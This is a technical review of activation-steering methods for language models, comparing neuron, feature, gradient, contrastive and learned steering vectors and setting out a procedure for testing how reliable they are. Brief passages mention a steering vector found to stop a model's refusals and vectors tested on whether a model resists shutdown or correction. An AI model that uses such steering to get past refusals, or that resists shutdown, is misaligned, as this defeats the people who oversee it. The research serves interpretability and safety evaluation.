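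In one example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Steering could go wrong here because the neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, and so writes $-w$. Adding $+w$ would presumably make "John" less likely.

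Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with the finding in *Power Steering* that the top singular vectors of different source layers point in different directions, because the direction a layer is most sensitive to can change even if every fixed direction keeps its meaning.

In their experiments on facts, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. The neuron with the highest attribution score may therefore be relevant to a fact without being enough, on its own, to change the model's answer.

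*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reached similar conclusions in a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's computational roles into "modes", and most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

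They chose the activations to remove separately for each forward pass, so the same 7.8% of neurons may not be enough for every input. A ranking from one prompt mostly identifies the neurons that fire strongly on that prompt. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, found that patterns such as entity tracking were visible among causally important neurons but not in the full population. This gives some reason to compare prompts after narrowing the list of neurons.

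Both of the larger studies mainly describe what neurons do when they are active. Steering adds a neuron's vector on inputs where the neuron may be inactive. Later layers might respond differently on those inputs, so the effect of steering needs to be tested separately.

### Steering with a neuron's output vector

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran such a test on open models. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and they steered with the fixed vector directly. Neuron vectors steered behavior about as well as trained methods. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

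This is good evidence that some neuron directions are useful outside the contexts that activate the neuron, but it isn't evidence for attribution scores, because Shone and Dunlap didn't select neurons by their contribution to a particular answer. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. These sources provide general information about each neuron rather than labeled examples of the target behavior, so the vectors are less likely to merely fit a few training prompts.

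Of the three sources, the J-lens readout is probably the most relevant to steering. It estimates what the vector $w$ tends to make the model say across many contexts, while the activating passages describe $a(x)$. A search based only on the description of its activations would have missed the "John" neuron.

### Using attribution to choose tokens

An attribution method can also help build a vector without supplying its direction. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. Its output measure is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, like $m$ but for whole answers.

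One steering method uses integrated gradients on each of 50 examples to find the three tokens that most favor the preferred answer and the three that most favor the rejected one. It replaces each group with baseline tokens and records how the activation at the last position changes at every layer. The first principal component of these changes gives one vector for each group, and the difference between the two is the steering vector. At test time, the method adds this vector at every layer and position and rescales each activation to its original length.

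The ranking does not have to transfer across inputs, because Nguyen and colleagues compute a new one for every example and apply only the resulting vector to new inputs. For the text tasks, they derived the vector from the 50 examples, set its strength using other examples, and tested it on the rest.

They also varied how the method chose tokens. The table gives accuracy (%) for Llama-3.1-8B on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a supplied text. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

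| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 |
| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 |
| Plain gradients | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 |

Random tokens already raised accuracy by more than four points on two of the tests, so the rest of the procedure accounts for part of the gain. Replacing plain gradients with integrated ones added another 5.7 points on both of those tests, more than plain gradients gained over random tokens. Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients because plain gradients shrink when a model is confident. Saturation may not be the whole explanation, though, since SmoothGrad achieved more than half of the same improvement without a path to a baseline. Plain gradients may also be too sensitive to the exact input. (The size of the Toxigen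 gain is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives the unsteered model 51.2% instead of 48.1%.)

The vectors also worked on datasets other than the ones they were built from, which is a stronger test of transfer than new questions from the same dataset. A vector built from Toxigen lowered Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.18 to 1.15, while a standard contrastive vector lowered it to 2.89. In a vision-language model, a vector built to reduce hallucinations on one benchmark raised accuracy on another from 79.9% to 84.1%, only half a point more than the best competing method.

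Nguyen and colleagues also report that the first principal component explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the activation changes. They take this to indicate a dominant shared direction and cite it as a sign of reliability. But variance ignores sign, as the average of squared gradients does, so the figure could be just as high if half of the examples pushed in the opposite direction. The results on held-out data are much better evidence of reliability.

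### Choosing features by what they do

Sparse autoencoders offer another set of components, called features. Like a neuron, each feature has a fixed output vector and an activation $a(x)$ that depends on the input. Researchers often choose a feature because it activates on text about the concept they want, but this is evidence about $a(x)$, not about the effect of adding the vector.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. They multiplied each feature's output vector by the unembedding matrix and took the top 20 tokens as a description of the feature. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured

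$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. This takes a large step and observes the result, so saturation can't hide an effect as it can with a gradient.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in Gemma-2 fired on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

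Arad and colleagues then steered with features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models on 50 text openings. With all features included, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random didn't help. So a test on one neutral prompt predicted effects on other text, although Arad and colleagues appear to have tuned each feature's steering strength on the same texts they scored. The test is also somewhat circular, because the selection and the evaluation both reward the same 20 tokens.

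Arad and colleagues' results on AxBench avoid most of this circularity. A language model scored each response, up to a maximum of 2, on whether it expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. In their own runs, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of about 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of about 1.2. The nearly threefold improvement they report is relative to lower scores from an earlier study.

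The filtered average also covers fewer concepts than the published scores of the other methods, because AxBench pairs each concept with a particular feature, and discarding the feature removes its concept. Some of the apparent improvement could come from leaving out concepts that are hard to steer. A researcher who needs one of those concepts learns from the filter only that the paired feature may steer poorly.

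The output score probably also favors features that promote words directly. High scores were concentrated in the last third of the network, and features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. In the earlier example, an internal "spider" representation mattered because it led the model to answer "8". A feature that worked only this way would get a low output score, since the score is based on whether words like "spider" show up in the output.

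Correlation with a behavior is also an unreliable way to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the most correlated activations was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose vectors resembled the direction of a trained classifier tended to steer about equally well, even when correlation ranked them differently. One likely reason is that autoencoders often split a concept among several features, so the few best correlates can leave out useful parts of it.

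Features that look alike may have different effects on the same prompt. An experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a prompt. One group had three features that appeared to be about blue, tested on the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" The intervention multiplied each feature's activation by a negative number, so, as with ablation, a feature could fail to change the answer because it was barely active on that prompt.

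## Comparison with contrastive and learned steering vectors

Contrastive and learned vectors are the main alternatives to directions from gradients and Jacobians. On a standard set of behaviors, contrastive vectors move about a third of inputs the wrong way, although on some simple tasks they transfer almost perfectly between wordings. Learned vectors seem to steer better than contrastive ones, but they need more compute. In the few direct comparisons with gradient and Jacobian directions, no method is consistently better.

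### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues applied to Llama 2 in 2024, starts from questions with two possible answers. One answer shows the behavior of interest ($y^+$) and the other doesn't ($y^-$). For each question $x_i$, the method appends one answer, runs the model and records the activation at the answer token, then repeats this with the other answer. The steering vector is the mean difference:

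$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\big].$$

Both runs contain the same question, so most of the information about the question cancels. If the answer that shows the behavior is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, averaging should also cancel the difference between the two words. This leaves what the answers that show the behavior have in common.

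This calculation doesn't depend on what later layers do with the vector. A small push along the mean gradient always raises the average $m$ over the contexts used to compute that gradient, but a small push along a contrastive vector may not raise it, even on the vector's own training examples.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that contrastive vectors often have the opposite of their intended effect on individual inputs, and that their success depends mainly on the dataset. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this on 36 datasets about an assistant's personality, political views and potentially dangerous attitudes. They computed each vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Their metric was the logit of the answer that shows the behavior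 minus the logit of the other answer.

The average effect across datasets was positive, but about a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. A useless direction should move about half of the inputs the wrong way, so the worst vectors were no better than chance by this measure. If the effects within a dataset are normally distributed, the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations above zero when a third of inputs are anti-steerable, and 1.9 when 3% are.

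When Braun and colleagues used 5 to 30 training examples, vectors for the same behavior varied widely. With 200 to 500, vectors from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. They had estimated the mean difference very precisely, but it was still the wrong direction for many inputs, and a larger training set would not have fixed this.

They also computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and worked examples. Vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 but steered about equally well. This can happen because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.07 can each have a cosine similarity as high as 0.73 with the same gradient, and the parts in which they differ then have no first-order effect on $m$.

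Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors added at one layer can produce indistinguishable behavior. They found that perturbations perpendicular to the original vectors worked nearly as well. So a contrastive vector that steers well isn't necessarily the direction the model uses to represent the behavior.

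### Predicting success from the training activations

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences $d_i = h(x_i,y_i^+) - h(x_i,y_i^-)$ and their mean $s$. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along $s$. In the six most steerable datasets, the individual differences mostly pointed the same way and the two groups were fully separate. In the six least steerable, some differences were close to perpendicular to $s$.

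Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations.

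This is closely related to the coherence ratio for gradients. If we paired positive and negative activations at random, the coherence ratio of the differences would be

$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}\,d\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|d\|^2} = \frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}},$$

so an SNR of 0.25 would correspond to a ratio of 0.2. In the real data, both activations in a pair come from the same question, which makes the differences more consistent than this.

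Across the six models, the correlation between SNR and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. With all models pooled, it was 0.76, so SNR accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. Directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well as SNR. The intrinsic dimension of the differences, a measure of how complex their shape is, predicted very little.

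Vector length may account for part of the correlation between SNR and steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against the multiplier $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ multiplies the vector at its original length, doubling that length doubles the first-order slope and quadruples the numerator of the SNR. Directional agreement doesn't depend on length but performs similarly, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Rescaling every vector to the same length would show how much of the correlation comes from length.

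Their slope is also an average over inputs, so it can't show how many inputs are anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues' results are more useful for that, though they cover only one model.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* seems to contradict both studies, since it found that the distance between positive and negative activations doesn't predict steering success. The results may differ because distance alone doesn't account for the spread of the activations. Two groups 10 units apart separate well if each has a spread of 2 and badly if each has a spread of 50.

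You also can't tell from agreement between activation differences whether the gradients agree. Suppose every $d_i$ is $(1, 0)$, so they agree perfectly. If half of the new inputs have gradient $(1, 0)$ and half have $(-1, 0)$, the vector moves half of them the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes steering failures to a mismatch between a fixed linear shift and behaviors the model represents nonlinearly. This example fits that explanation, because the gradient can change between inputs only if the model is nonlinear.

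### The same task in a different wording

Results are much better when the vector represents a simple task instead of a personality trait. A function vector is a contrastive vector that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. Nadaf (2026) computed function vectors by subtracting the mean activation on prompts with incorrect examples of a task from the mean on prompts with correct ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tests whether a vector from one prompt template, such as "The opposite of X is", works with another, such as "antonym(X) =". The study covered 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 4,032 transfers in total.

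The table shows accuracy for some of the tasks in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Capital of a country | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Capitalize a word | 41.3% | 34.8% |

Average accuracy fell only from 61% to 56% across the nine tasks with at least 10% accuracy on the original template. The vectors had already failed on the other three tasks in this model, so there was little to transfer. One of those three, naming a word's category, had 8.5% accuracy in this model but 90.2% in the base version of Gemma-2-9B. Failure on a task in one model is therefore weak evidence that the task can't be steered.

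Vectors transferred no better between templates of the same style, such as two questions, than between templates of different styles. Most of the variation in transfer came from the quality of the original vector. A vector's accuracy on its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on other templates. The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors added almost nothing to predictions of transfer once the task was known.

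There are two reasons to read these numbers cautiously. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and at least eight steering strengths, which favors the vectors. Every template also includes a word such as "antonym" or "capital", which gives the model some indication of the task. Accuracy without steering or examples correlated with steering success at 0.73 to 0.87, which suggests that the vectors mostly strengthen abilities the model already has. Still, the vectors raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and almost never reduced it.

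Nadaf also found, surprisingly, that the vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, well before the right answer became visible in the unsteered activations. The logit lens generally revealed the answer only in layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked although the logit lens didn't reveal the answer at any layer, by a lenient standard.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses the logit lens to choose the layer for contrastive steering and reports that this method predicts success across 24 pairs of concepts and five models. In a demonstration, adding a "Paris" vector at the recommended layer changed answers of "London" in two small models, while adding it at a middle layer did nothing.

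The two findings are compatible if the vectors have different functions. A "Paris" vector contains the answer and only has to reach the output, so it can work in a late layer. A "give the capital" vector has to act before the model looks up the capital, when the logit lens can't yet detect the answer. Relying only on the logit lens could therefore lead someone to pick a layer much too late for the second kind of vector.

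### How a contrast is related to a mean gradient

A contrastive vector and a mean gradient come from very different calculations, but under certain conditions each determines the other. The connection is Stein's lemma. If the activation $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then for any smooth function $f$ that doesn't grow too fast,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\mu)\,f(h)\big].$$

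In one dimension, the proof is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density $\varphi$ has derivative $\varphi'(h) = -\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\varphi(h)$, so

$$\int f'(h)\,\varphi(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,\varphi'(h)\,dh = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (h-\mu)\,f(h)\,\varphi(h)\,dh .$$

The left side requires derivatives of the model. The right side only requires its activations and outputs, which forward passes can supply.

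Now let $f(h)$ be the probability that the model answers "yes", with average value $p$. Let $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ be the mean activation when the answer is "yes" and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the mean when it is "no". The expectation on the right side of the lemma is then $p(1-p)(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})$, so

$$\bar g = p(1-p)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}).$$

The mean gradient is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance. This multiplication, called whitening, shrinks the components along directions in which activations vary a lot and enlarges those along directions in which they vary little.

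Suppose that $p = 0.5$, the difference of means is $(4, 1)$, and the activations have variance 16 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The mean gradient is $\tfrac14(4/16,\, 1/1) = (0.0625, 0.25)$. The contrastive vector points mostly along the first coordinate and the gradient mostly along the second, and their cosine similarity is 0.47. A small push along the contrastive vector therefore raises the probability of "yes" 47% as much as a push of the same length along the gradient.

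The contrastive vector looks better if we measure a step relative to how much activations normally vary. Rearranging the formula shows that the difference of means is proportional to $\Sigma\bar g$, which an earlier section showed is the best displacement by that measure. In the example, the contrastive vector has about a third more effect than the gradient when both steps are the same size by this measure. This may be one reason why plain differences of means work, and why whitening doesn't necessarily improve a steering vector.

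The formula relies on several assumptions that don't hold exactly for a language model:

- Activations aren't Gaussian, so the two sides of the lemma can differ.
- The output depends on more than one activation. An earlier word might determine the answer through a separate path and also leave a trace in the activation, without any later layer using the trace. The difference of means is then nonzero, but the gradient is zero and small pushes do nothing.
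- In CAA, the labels come from the researcher instead of the model. The whitened difference then approximates the gradient of a function that predicts the label, which may have little to do with the model's own answer.
- With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. A common solution is to use $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result points the same way as the plain difference of means, so the choice of $\lambda$ can matter a lot.

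The difference of means also depends on the mix of prompts. If most "yes" examples are about animals and most "no" examples are about cities, it partly separates animals from cities. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the coefficient of a linear probe, a classifier trained on activations, splits exactly into a part from differences within groups of prompts and a part from differences between groups. The paper therefore compares probe coefficients with mean gradients and small steering effects within each group before combining the results.

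In Drechsel and Herbold's direct comparison of the two directions, the mean gradient did better, but mainly when they selected the layer for each task. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes a stricter design for correcting a model's choice of action. For Gemma, it averages the normalized gradient differences from 401 training errors and compares the result with a difference of means that also points from the error to the required action. It doesn't search over layers, signs, examples or strengths for the gradient direction, so favorable selection can't give that direction an advantage.

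### The template lens against the J-lens

Anthropic built a whitened difference of means to extend the J-lens, which has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages on varied topics that lead up to the word without using it. For word $w$, the template vector at a given layer is

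$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the mean activation at the end of that word's passages, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all words. By Stein's lemma, $t_w$ approximates the mean gradient of the probability that $w$ comes next. It differs from the J-lens in using probabilities instead of the final residual stream, but the two should be similar if the assumptions roughly hold.

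The two methods performed similarly on single-token words. On a new set of two-step questions, the template lens was slightly worse at revealing the unspoken intermediate concept and somewhat better at changing the answer through a swap. On the original 50 questions, it was better at revealing concepts and worse at swaps. The new set had only 53 single-token swaps, so each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points, and these small differences don't show that either method is better.

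The J-lens did much worse on longer words, both at revealing concepts and at swaps, while the template lens performed about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed this to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first tokens produced neither change.

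This is good evidence that a direction computed without derivatives can control the same hidden steps as an averaged Jacobian. It isn't evidence that ordinary contrastive vectors can, because the template lens adds whitening and averages over a wide range of passages.

In early layers, the template lens also sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the second failed assumption would predict. Clues in a passage may make an answer predictable from an activation before the model has worked it out, and a difference of means can't distinguish this correlation from a causal effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest adding causal measurements to the method. They also removed by hand a few irrelevant words that appeared in a large share of readouts.

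### Vectors learned from many examples

A learned vector avoids the assumptions behind a difference of means because training measures the vector's effect directly. The simplest version collects prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$ that show the wanted behavior, and minimizes

$$L(v) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_t \log p\big(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t};\, v\big),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the response and the model runs with $v$ added at the chosen layer. The model's weights stay fixed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a comparison of steering methods, calls this method SSV.

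If $v$ starts at zero, the first step of gradient descent is along the mean gradient of the log-probability of the responses. Later steps recompute the gradient at the current $v$, so training accounts for curvature. The earlier pair of contexts had identical gradients but different curvatures, with effects $2\alpha - \alpha^2/2$ and $2\alpha - 2\alpha^2$. The sum of these effects is largest at $\alpha = 0.8$, where they are 1.28 and 0.32. Training would therefore find a strength that works in both contexts, which can't be determined from the gradients alone.

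Training also gives more weight to inputs that the steered model still gets wrong. With two possible answers, the gradient of $\log p(\text{yes})$ is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of $m$. An input at $m = -3$ therefore gets a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the weight of 0.05 for an input at $m = 3$. This should reduce the number of anti-steerable inputs, although a single vector still can't follow conflicting gradients.

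Other methods change the objective or the intervention. ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. RePS trains a vector on preferences between responses, rewarding the behavior when the vector is added and the opposite behavior when it is subtracted. If the vector's effect at strength $\alpha$ is $a\alpha + b\alpha^2$, the difference between adding and subtracting it is $2a\alpha$, so RePS favors directions with a strong linear effect over those that work only through curvature.

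Some recent methods adapt the steering to the current activation instead of adding a fixed vector. PSR combines a learned direction with a gate that sets the steering strength from the current activation. ODESteer follows the gradient of a separately trained function over several small steps, so the direction can change as the activation moves.

The concept-steering benchmark AxBench (2025) compares many of these approaches on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the original results, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt, in which the question "How can I make a cake?" follows an instruction to mention programming constructs and data structures, even where they aren't relevant.

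Prompting is the baseline a steering vector has to beat if the aim is only to change the output. It isn't a substitute for steering when an auditor wants to test what an internal direction does, or when the model might recognize the instruction and react to it.

Differences of means were among the best methods on a separate AxBench test, which measures how well a method detects a concept in text. As with concept activation vectors, a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well. Sparse autoencoder features did badly on both tests, but Arad and colleagues later nearly doubled the steering score at one layer by choosing features by their effect on the output. The original steering result was therefore partly due to how researchers had selected the features.

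Hewitt makes the strongest case for learned vectors. He claims that they steer better than differences of means, with less damage to quality, based on two earlier studies and his own comparison, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. He adds that they interfere less with other behaviors. Both methods can produce the same kind of intervention, a fixed vector added to the activations, so a poor result from a contrastive vector may mean that the method of estimating it was poor, not that fixed vectors can't control the behavior.

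Training can produce a vector whose effect changes with its strength. Hewitt's vector steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths, so researchers should trust a learned vector only near the strength used in training.

A vector can also score well through a narrow effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained vectors by reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, and the vectors achieved a large part of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model. But the last-layer vector worked mostly by replacing the first token of the response. This may be a good way to start a chain of reasoning, but it would not transfer to a setting where the response has already begun.

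### Data, labels and compute

The table compares what each method needs to produce a direction. It leaves out the cost of testing different strengths.

| Method | Examples | Labels | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | 250 questions per behavior in Braun and colleagues' tests | Which answer shows the behavior | Two forward passes per question |
| Template vector | A few hundred passages per word | The word that each passage leads up to | One forward pass per passage |
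| Mean gradient | 401 errors in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* | The right and wrong answer to each | A forward and backward pass per example |
| J-lens vector | 100 to 1,000 samples of ordinary text | None | One backward pass per sample for one word, or 4,096 for all words |
| Learned vector | Many prompts with responses | A wanted response, and sometimes an unwanted one | A forward and backward pass per example, repeated throughout training |
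| Singular vectors | One prompt | None | About 15 passes per pair of layers |
| MELBO | One prompt | None | Many forward and backward passes per vector |

The last two methods need more labeling than the table suggests, because someone has to find out which vector produces the wanted behavior. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* notes that Mack had to search through 32 MELBO vectors for one that stopped refusals. Searching all 378 layer pairs of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with power iteration takes nearly 6,000 passes, many more than a contrastive vector needs, and someone still has to read the steered responses afterward.

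J-lens vectors are built from words instead of examples, which only helps if words describe the behavior well. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) built steering vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few tokens related to each behavior. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviors, such as writing in capital letters. For complex behaviors that a few words can't capture, they were unreliable and made the model hallucinate.

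### Seven evaluations on Qwen3-14B

Ayyub and Strand compared singular vectors, MELBO and contrastive vectors on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of Anthropic's questions about AI risk. They scored each vector by the logit difference between answers at the first token, and also had a language model judge full responses. Singular vectors and MELBO beat contrastive vectors both on the kind of question used to derive the vector and in transfer to the other evaluations. MELBO did modestly better than singular vectors in the judged responses.

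An earlier experiment in *Power Steering* compared four methods on two behaviors, whether the model accepts correction by humans and whether it resists being shut down. The singular vectors and the MELBO vectors came from a single question about accepting correction. The contrastive vector came from 150 questions covering both behaviors, and the fourth method summed the Jacobians of 32 such questions before computing singular vectors. The experiment then tested each vector on 60 questions about each behavior.

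All four methods shifted the median logit difference in the intended direction, but each left many questions on the wrong side. They all worked better on questions about correction than on those about shutdown. Summing Jacobians over 32 questions gave about the same result as using one, even though the 32 included both behaviors. The post suggests that the single question may already have revealed a direction the model uses in general, in which case the Jacobians of the other questions would mostly have repeated it.

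Selection may also help explain why one prompt did so well. The three Jacobian-based and optimized methods each produced 12 vectors, and the post chose the best of each 12 by its effect on the same questions used for evaluation. If 12 useless vectors had effects that varied with a standard deviation of 1, the best would still average 1.6. The single contrastive vector had no such advantage, so the singular vectors and MELBO may outperform it by less than it appears. A fair test would choose the vectors on one set of questions and compare them on another.

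The contrastive vector's one clear advantage was that the model still gave a recognizable answer at every strength tested. With the other methods, unclear answers became much more common at high strengths, usually in only one of the two steering directions. However, the contrastive vector acted at layer 22 and the others at layer 7, so the others had 15 more layers in which to disrupt the model. Testing all the methods at the same layer would show whether the contrastive direction itself disrupts the model less.

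Questionnaires may also be a poor guide to what a steered model does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied nine ways of computing steering vectors to four open models. They steered at the same strength while a model answered questions about its willingness to take risks and while it performed a risk-taking task. Largely separate directions controlled the model's answers and its behavior on the task. A vector that makes Qwen3-14B say it would accept being shut down might therefore have little effect on how it acts when someone tries to shut it down.

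## How to measure and report the reliability of an intervention

The success rate of an intervention depends on the inputs researchers tested, the measure they used, and the settings they tried before choosing one to report. Two careful experiments on the same vector can therefore give very different rates. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by making these choices before they see the final test data.

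### A test procedure

1. Define the population of contexts that the claim covers, such as English yes/no questions that the unsteered model answers with "no". Record how many inputs each filter removes.
2. Divide the contexts into three sets, keeping related prompts in the same set.
3. Compute the direction on the first set.
4. Choose the layer, token positions, sign and strength on the second set, then fix them.
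5. Fix the success criterion, and prepare control vectors and a prompt that asks for the same behavior.
6. Run the third set at the chosen strength. Also run it at several weaker and stronger settings, without using the results to change the choice.
7. For each input, record whether the behavior moved as intended, stayed the same or moved the wrong way. Measure coherence and performance on unrelated tasks in the same runs.
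8. Calculate an interval for the success rate that allows for related prompts.

Step 2 matters because prompts are often variants of one another. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, groups of social-norm questions describe the same behavior in the same setting under different conditions. The study kept all questions with the same setting and behavior in the same set, so the test questions weren't close variants of the ones that produced the vector.

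For step 4, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose one strength per method on separate calibration data and keep it for every later test. If two strengths score about equally well, they prefer the one whose neighboring strengths also score well. On questions about hallucination, a contrastive vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's control score from 0.59 to 0.78. At the same strength, the score was 0.72 with a changed prompt template and 0.67 with role prompts.

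Step 7 is necessary because the same average can come from very different effects on individual questions. If accuracy on 100 questions rises from 50% to 70%, the intervention might have corrected 20 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 45 and made 25 wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures effect size and reliability separately. Luo and colleagues also look at the worst results. Their vector against sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) raised a logit difference in Qwen3-14B by 4.2 on average, but lowered it by at least 1.5 on seven of the 128 questions.

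The "unchanged" group needs a threshold set in advance, because a logit difference almost never stays exactly the same. For sampled text, the variation between repeated unsteered answers is a reasonable threshold.

### Controls and strength

Any large enough push changes a model's output, so researchers need to compare a vector with other pushes of the same size. The usual matched-norm control uses random vectors of equal length at the same layer and positions. If none of $B$ random vectors does as well as the tested vector, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 random vectors.

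Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead match vectors by KL divergence, a measure of how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, which they calculate on unrelated prompts. For a small vector with length $c$ and direction $v$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12 c^2\, v^\top F v ,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for the real vector as for a random one, the random vector has to be twice as long to disturb the model equally. A control of equal length would be too weak in that case.

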